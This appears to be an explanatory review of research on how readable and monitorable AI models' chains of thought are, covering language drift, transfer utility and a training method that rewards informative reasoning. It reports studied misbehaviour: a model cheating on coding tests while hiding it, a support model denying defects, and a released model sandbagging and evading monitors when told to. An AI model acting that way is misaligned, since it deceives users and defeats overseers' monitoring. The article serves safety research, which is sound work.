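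That difference in practice probably explains why DeepSeek's model lost so little performance. DeepSeek's rule kept the model to a language in which it already reasoned well, whereas Qi and colleagues made models switch away from such a language. A developer with Thai-speaking users might do better to let the model think in English and translate the chain of thought after it answers. The translation could not lower accuracy because the answer would already be fixed, and translating sentence by sentence would keep every step. Qi and colleagues did not test this option.

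### English that stops meaning what it says

A chain of thought can also become hard to understand while staying in English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) calls this language drift. A mild example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. At the other extreme, an outside evaluation of GPT-5 found fragments such as "Ear illusions." in its reasoning. Such text may still help the model. Sullivan and Koller cite an earlier finding that models performed considerably worse when researchers removed the illegible parts of their reasoning.

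Their explanation starts from the reward. Reinforcement learning of this kind scores only the final answer, so nothing in it keeps the reasoning close to ordinary language. Fine-tuning on written examples does, because the model has to imitate them. To make this precise, the paper defines drift as a distance between the text people would write and the text the model writes:

> drift = average over prompts of KL(human distribution ‖ model's distribution)

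The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to something people often write. With drift defined this way, the paper proves that it has no upper limit under reinforcement learning and a finite one under fine-tuning. These results describe how much drift training allows, not how much a real training run will produce.

A third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers at the frontier can't improve monitorability without harming performance. This conclusion is much stronger than the proof supports, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose 90% of people answer a question with 13 and 10% with 14, and 13 is right. If a model lowers its probability of answering 14 from 1% to 0.0001%, that answer's contribution to the drift rises from 0.23 to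 1.15. The contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so even a model that reasons in perfect English can drift indefinitely as it stops making human mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept writing typical human reasoning on a task too hard for most people, and still reached the right answers, its words would have to mean something different from usual. But the model could also learn to write the clear, correct solutions that people produce only occasionally. The theorem does not rule this out, and they have not yet tested it experimentally.

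Their experiments instead test whether reinforcement learning leads to less readable reasoning than fine-tuning. They trained each of three small models on grade-school maths five times with each method. Other small models then read part of a chain of thought, without the question, and predicted which answer it would lead to. For Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, these predictions were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. The gap remained when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, there was almost no difference.

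Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already do much of the maths and mainly had to learn to stop writing once it had answered, while Llama and Gemma had to discover new ways to solve the problems. The results fit that explanation, but they cover only three models, and Llama and Gemma still solved only 23% and 12% of the problems, respectively, after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models had also learned directly from solutions written for people to read, so their clarity is to be expected.

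### Finishing another model's reasoning

Using weaker models as readers is also the idea behind transfer utility, the score that Roytburg and colleagues gave their 12 open models for how well Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B could finish their partial reasoning. The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. The main score is the small models' average accuracy over all the cuts:

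> transfer utility = (accuracy after the first 2% + accuracy after 4% + … + accuracy after 100%) ÷ 50

The score is high if a small model succeeds early, which suggests that each part of the reasoning gives the reader something to build on. A chain of thought that skips steps or saves the crucial idea for the end scores lower. Stating the answer early could also raise the score, so the researchers ranked the models again using only the text before the answer first appeared. Their order stayed broadly the same (average correlation 0.84).

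According to the paper's abstract, the chains of thought from the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest. The paper's table doesn't support the claim about performance. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models were the most accurate and did rank low, but the next two in accuracy, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third. Magistral Small, seventh in accuracy, ranked last.

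The reported correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility appears to treat each model's result on each task as a separate data point. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is about −0.17, and it becomes +0.27 without the two OpenAI models. The apparent trade-off therefore depends heavily on two models from one company, which may have trained them to write tersely to cut costs.

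Even a strong correlation would not show that training for accuracy makes reasoning less useful to others, because the 12 models also differ in size, training data, developer and writing habits. For example, Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. To test the cause, researchers would have to train one model further for accuracy alone and measure transfer utility during the training.

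The score also depends on the reader. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers used stronger small models as readers, but they did not test human readers. A person might prefer a terse argument to the repetitive text that helped Phi-3-Mini.

### Paying for informative reasoning

The studies so far measure readability or enforce one narrow aspect of it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to train for a broader property, monitorability. This is how well a reader, usually another model, can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. They reward the model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They don't use a monitor in training because rewarding a model for a monitor's approval can teach it to please or evade that monitor.

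For each prompt *x*, the model writes several chains of thought, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, each followed by an output, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ. The reward for the *i*th pair is:

> rewardᵢ = (1 ÷ length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over all k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after its own chain of thought, and the second measures how likely it is after a typical chain of thought for the same prompt. The average difference over many samples estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much better the output can be predicted from the prompt and the reasoning together than from the prompt alone.

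Suppose a one-token answer, "B", has a probability of 90% after its own chain of thought and 30% after each of three others (the numbers are invented). The average across all four is 45%, so the reward is log(0.90 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.69. If "B" had a probability of 90% after all four, the reward would be zero, however clear the reasoning was. A model therefore can't learn anything from this reward on questions where it always gives the same output.

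To concentrate on the worst cases, the researchers cap the reward at the same level for the most informative quarter of the chains of thought for each prompt, so the model gains nothing by making its best ones more informative.

The model itself supplies the probabilities in the formula, so a chain of thought in a private code that only the model could interpret could earn the full reward. This is one reason for the second part of the method, which limits how far the output may change for a given prompt and chain of thought. If "the price is 40, so buy" led the original model to buy, the trained model is penalized when the same words lead it to sell, which discourages it from giving old words new meanings.

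The model can still write different reasoning under the limit. It can describe what it was going to do anyway, which the paper calls revelation, or switch to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, which the paper calls replacement.

### Undoing the damage from shorter reasoning

In the main test of recovery, the researchers first made GPT-OSS-120B less monitorable by training it on graduate-level science questions with a penalty for long responses, a common way to save money. After 200 steps of this training, they applied the new reward. The language model GPT-5.6-Luna gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the output) and one for legibility. The monitorability score is the square root of their product.

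| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | AIME (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitorability, original | 3.794 | 3.958 | 3.869 |
| Monitorability, compressed | 3.480 | 3.872 | 3.628 |
| Lost monitorability recovered | 56.3% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| Token savings kept | 80.2% | 82.2% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy, compressed | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
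| Accuracy, after the repair | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The repair worked best on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions come from the same collection as the training questions. On AIME, it recovered less than a quarter of the lost monitorability and gave up more of the savings from compression. The losses were small. On GPQA-Diamond, compression lowered the monitorability score by 0.31 on a four-point scale, and the repair recovered about 0.18.

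The improvement did not reduce task performance. Compression had lowered accuracy on AIME by 19 points, and the training restored 5 of them. On each of the three sets, it recovered between 28% and 40% of the lost accuracy. When applied to the original, uncompressed model at the same setting, the training changed accuracy by less than a point on two sets and raised it by about 3 points on AIME. This is some of the best evidence that more informative reasoning need not lower accuracy.

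Without the limit on changes to the output, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 27.4%, the average chain of thought grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens, and the monitorability score was lower than with the limit.

A simpler explanation for the recovery is that the model wrote more. Anwar and colleagues trained a control that rewarded every extra token of reasoning, and they report that it was competitive in the compression test. In one of their examples, the models had to choose the true statement about neural networks from a list of ten. The compressed model noted that many were false, declared H true and answered H. The repaired model went through nearly all the alternatives and briefly explained why it rejected several. A reader can check more of the longer response, but both models chose H, and the extra sentences may not have affected that choice.

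### Three model judges and no people

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate the same chains of thought to test whether the gain depended on using GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge. The average improvement on GPQA-Diamond was 0.183, 0.192 and 0.191 across the three judges. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from one model's biases. But all three judges used the same instructions, and language models may all be biased toward text that looks thorough.

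The change in a score means more than the score itself. A recovery of 56.3% implies that the repaired model scored about 3.66 on GPQA-Diamond, but an appendix to the paper gives 3.47 for what seems to be the same kind of model. The gain over the compressed model is about 0.18 either way, so the two figures probably come from different rounds of grading. The gap between them is as large as the effect of the repair, so a developer who compared scores from different rounds could easily see an improvement that wasn't there.

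High scores are also weak evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, using Du and colleagues' method of rerunning the model from successive points in its reasoning. The original GPT-OSS-120B averaged 3.79 out of 4 with the judge, but only 41.9% of its chains of thought contained such a passage. A judge can therefore give nearly full marks to text that did not visibly influence the result. The lack of such a passage isn't proof of hidden reasoning, because on some questions the prompt alone may settle the answer. The repair raised the share in the compressed model from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the margins of error overlap heavily.

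A judge's rating is therefore reasonable evidence that a chain of thought is well formed and includes the steps a similar model would look for. To show that people can inspect it, researchers would need to have people read both versions and find errors, as contractors did in OpenAI's prover-verifier study.

Experiments with a known right answer are more convincing than ratings. In one, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs that passed the visible tests by cheating, without mentioning the cheating in its chain of thought. Hidden tests showed which programs worked.

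| Programs by Qwen2.5-7B | Cheated | Really worked | Cheating that the monitor caught | Honest work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training to hide its cheating | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After monitorability training | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After a reward for length alone | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Monitorability training with no limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

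Length does not explain the gain here, because the control wrote about as much as the repaired model, yet the monitor caught almost none of its cheating. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less rather than revealing more of its cheating, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

In another test, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. The training cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect and raised the share of denials a monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%.

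### The price in computation

More monitorable reasoning often takes more tokens. In one set of measurements on science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's median chain of thought was 681 tokens long originally, 230 after compression and 311 after the repair. The repair therefore made the compressed reasoning about a third longer, but it was still less than half its original length.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer who plans to run a large model at low reasoning effort could instead run a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and reveal more in its reasoning, but it uses more computation in total.

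The tradeoff isn't fixed, though. Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on prompts that asked for harmful content, without damaging its reasoning first. On HarmBench, one set of such prompts, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the average chain of thought shrank from 482 tokens to 429. Rewarding length alone made the monitor worse. The monitor improved partly because the trained model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then failed to carry it out.

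### What the laboratories said in late 2026

Companies that train the most capable models have mostly tried to keep reasoning readable by not training it directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, justifies this policy in *An Alien Mind* (2026) by arguing that a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought if training rewards only the outcome. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users partly to avoid pressure to make it more presentable.

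Pachocki also writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading chains of thought is "progressively diminishing", for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and rules about the text can't expose steps that aren't written.

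OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports this decline in a released model. Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. It calls preserving monitorability a core research goal but also wants auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a similar finding, according to Anwar and colleagues' summary. The model generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

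Monitorability training is in tension with the policy of leaving reasoning alone, because it directly rewards the wording of the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues argue that it is safer than training against a monitor, since the model never learns what a monitor looks for. To check whether the training made GPT-OSS-120B better at controlling its reasoning, they told the model to follow rules about how to write its chain of thought. The original model complied 3.2% of the time, the compressed one 9.1% and the repaired one 9.3%. Adjusted for length, the figures were 3.2%, 6.1% and 7.0%. The repair added little control but did not remove what compression had added. The researchers did not test whether the gains from monitorability training survive further training for performance, which any frontier model developer would want to continue.
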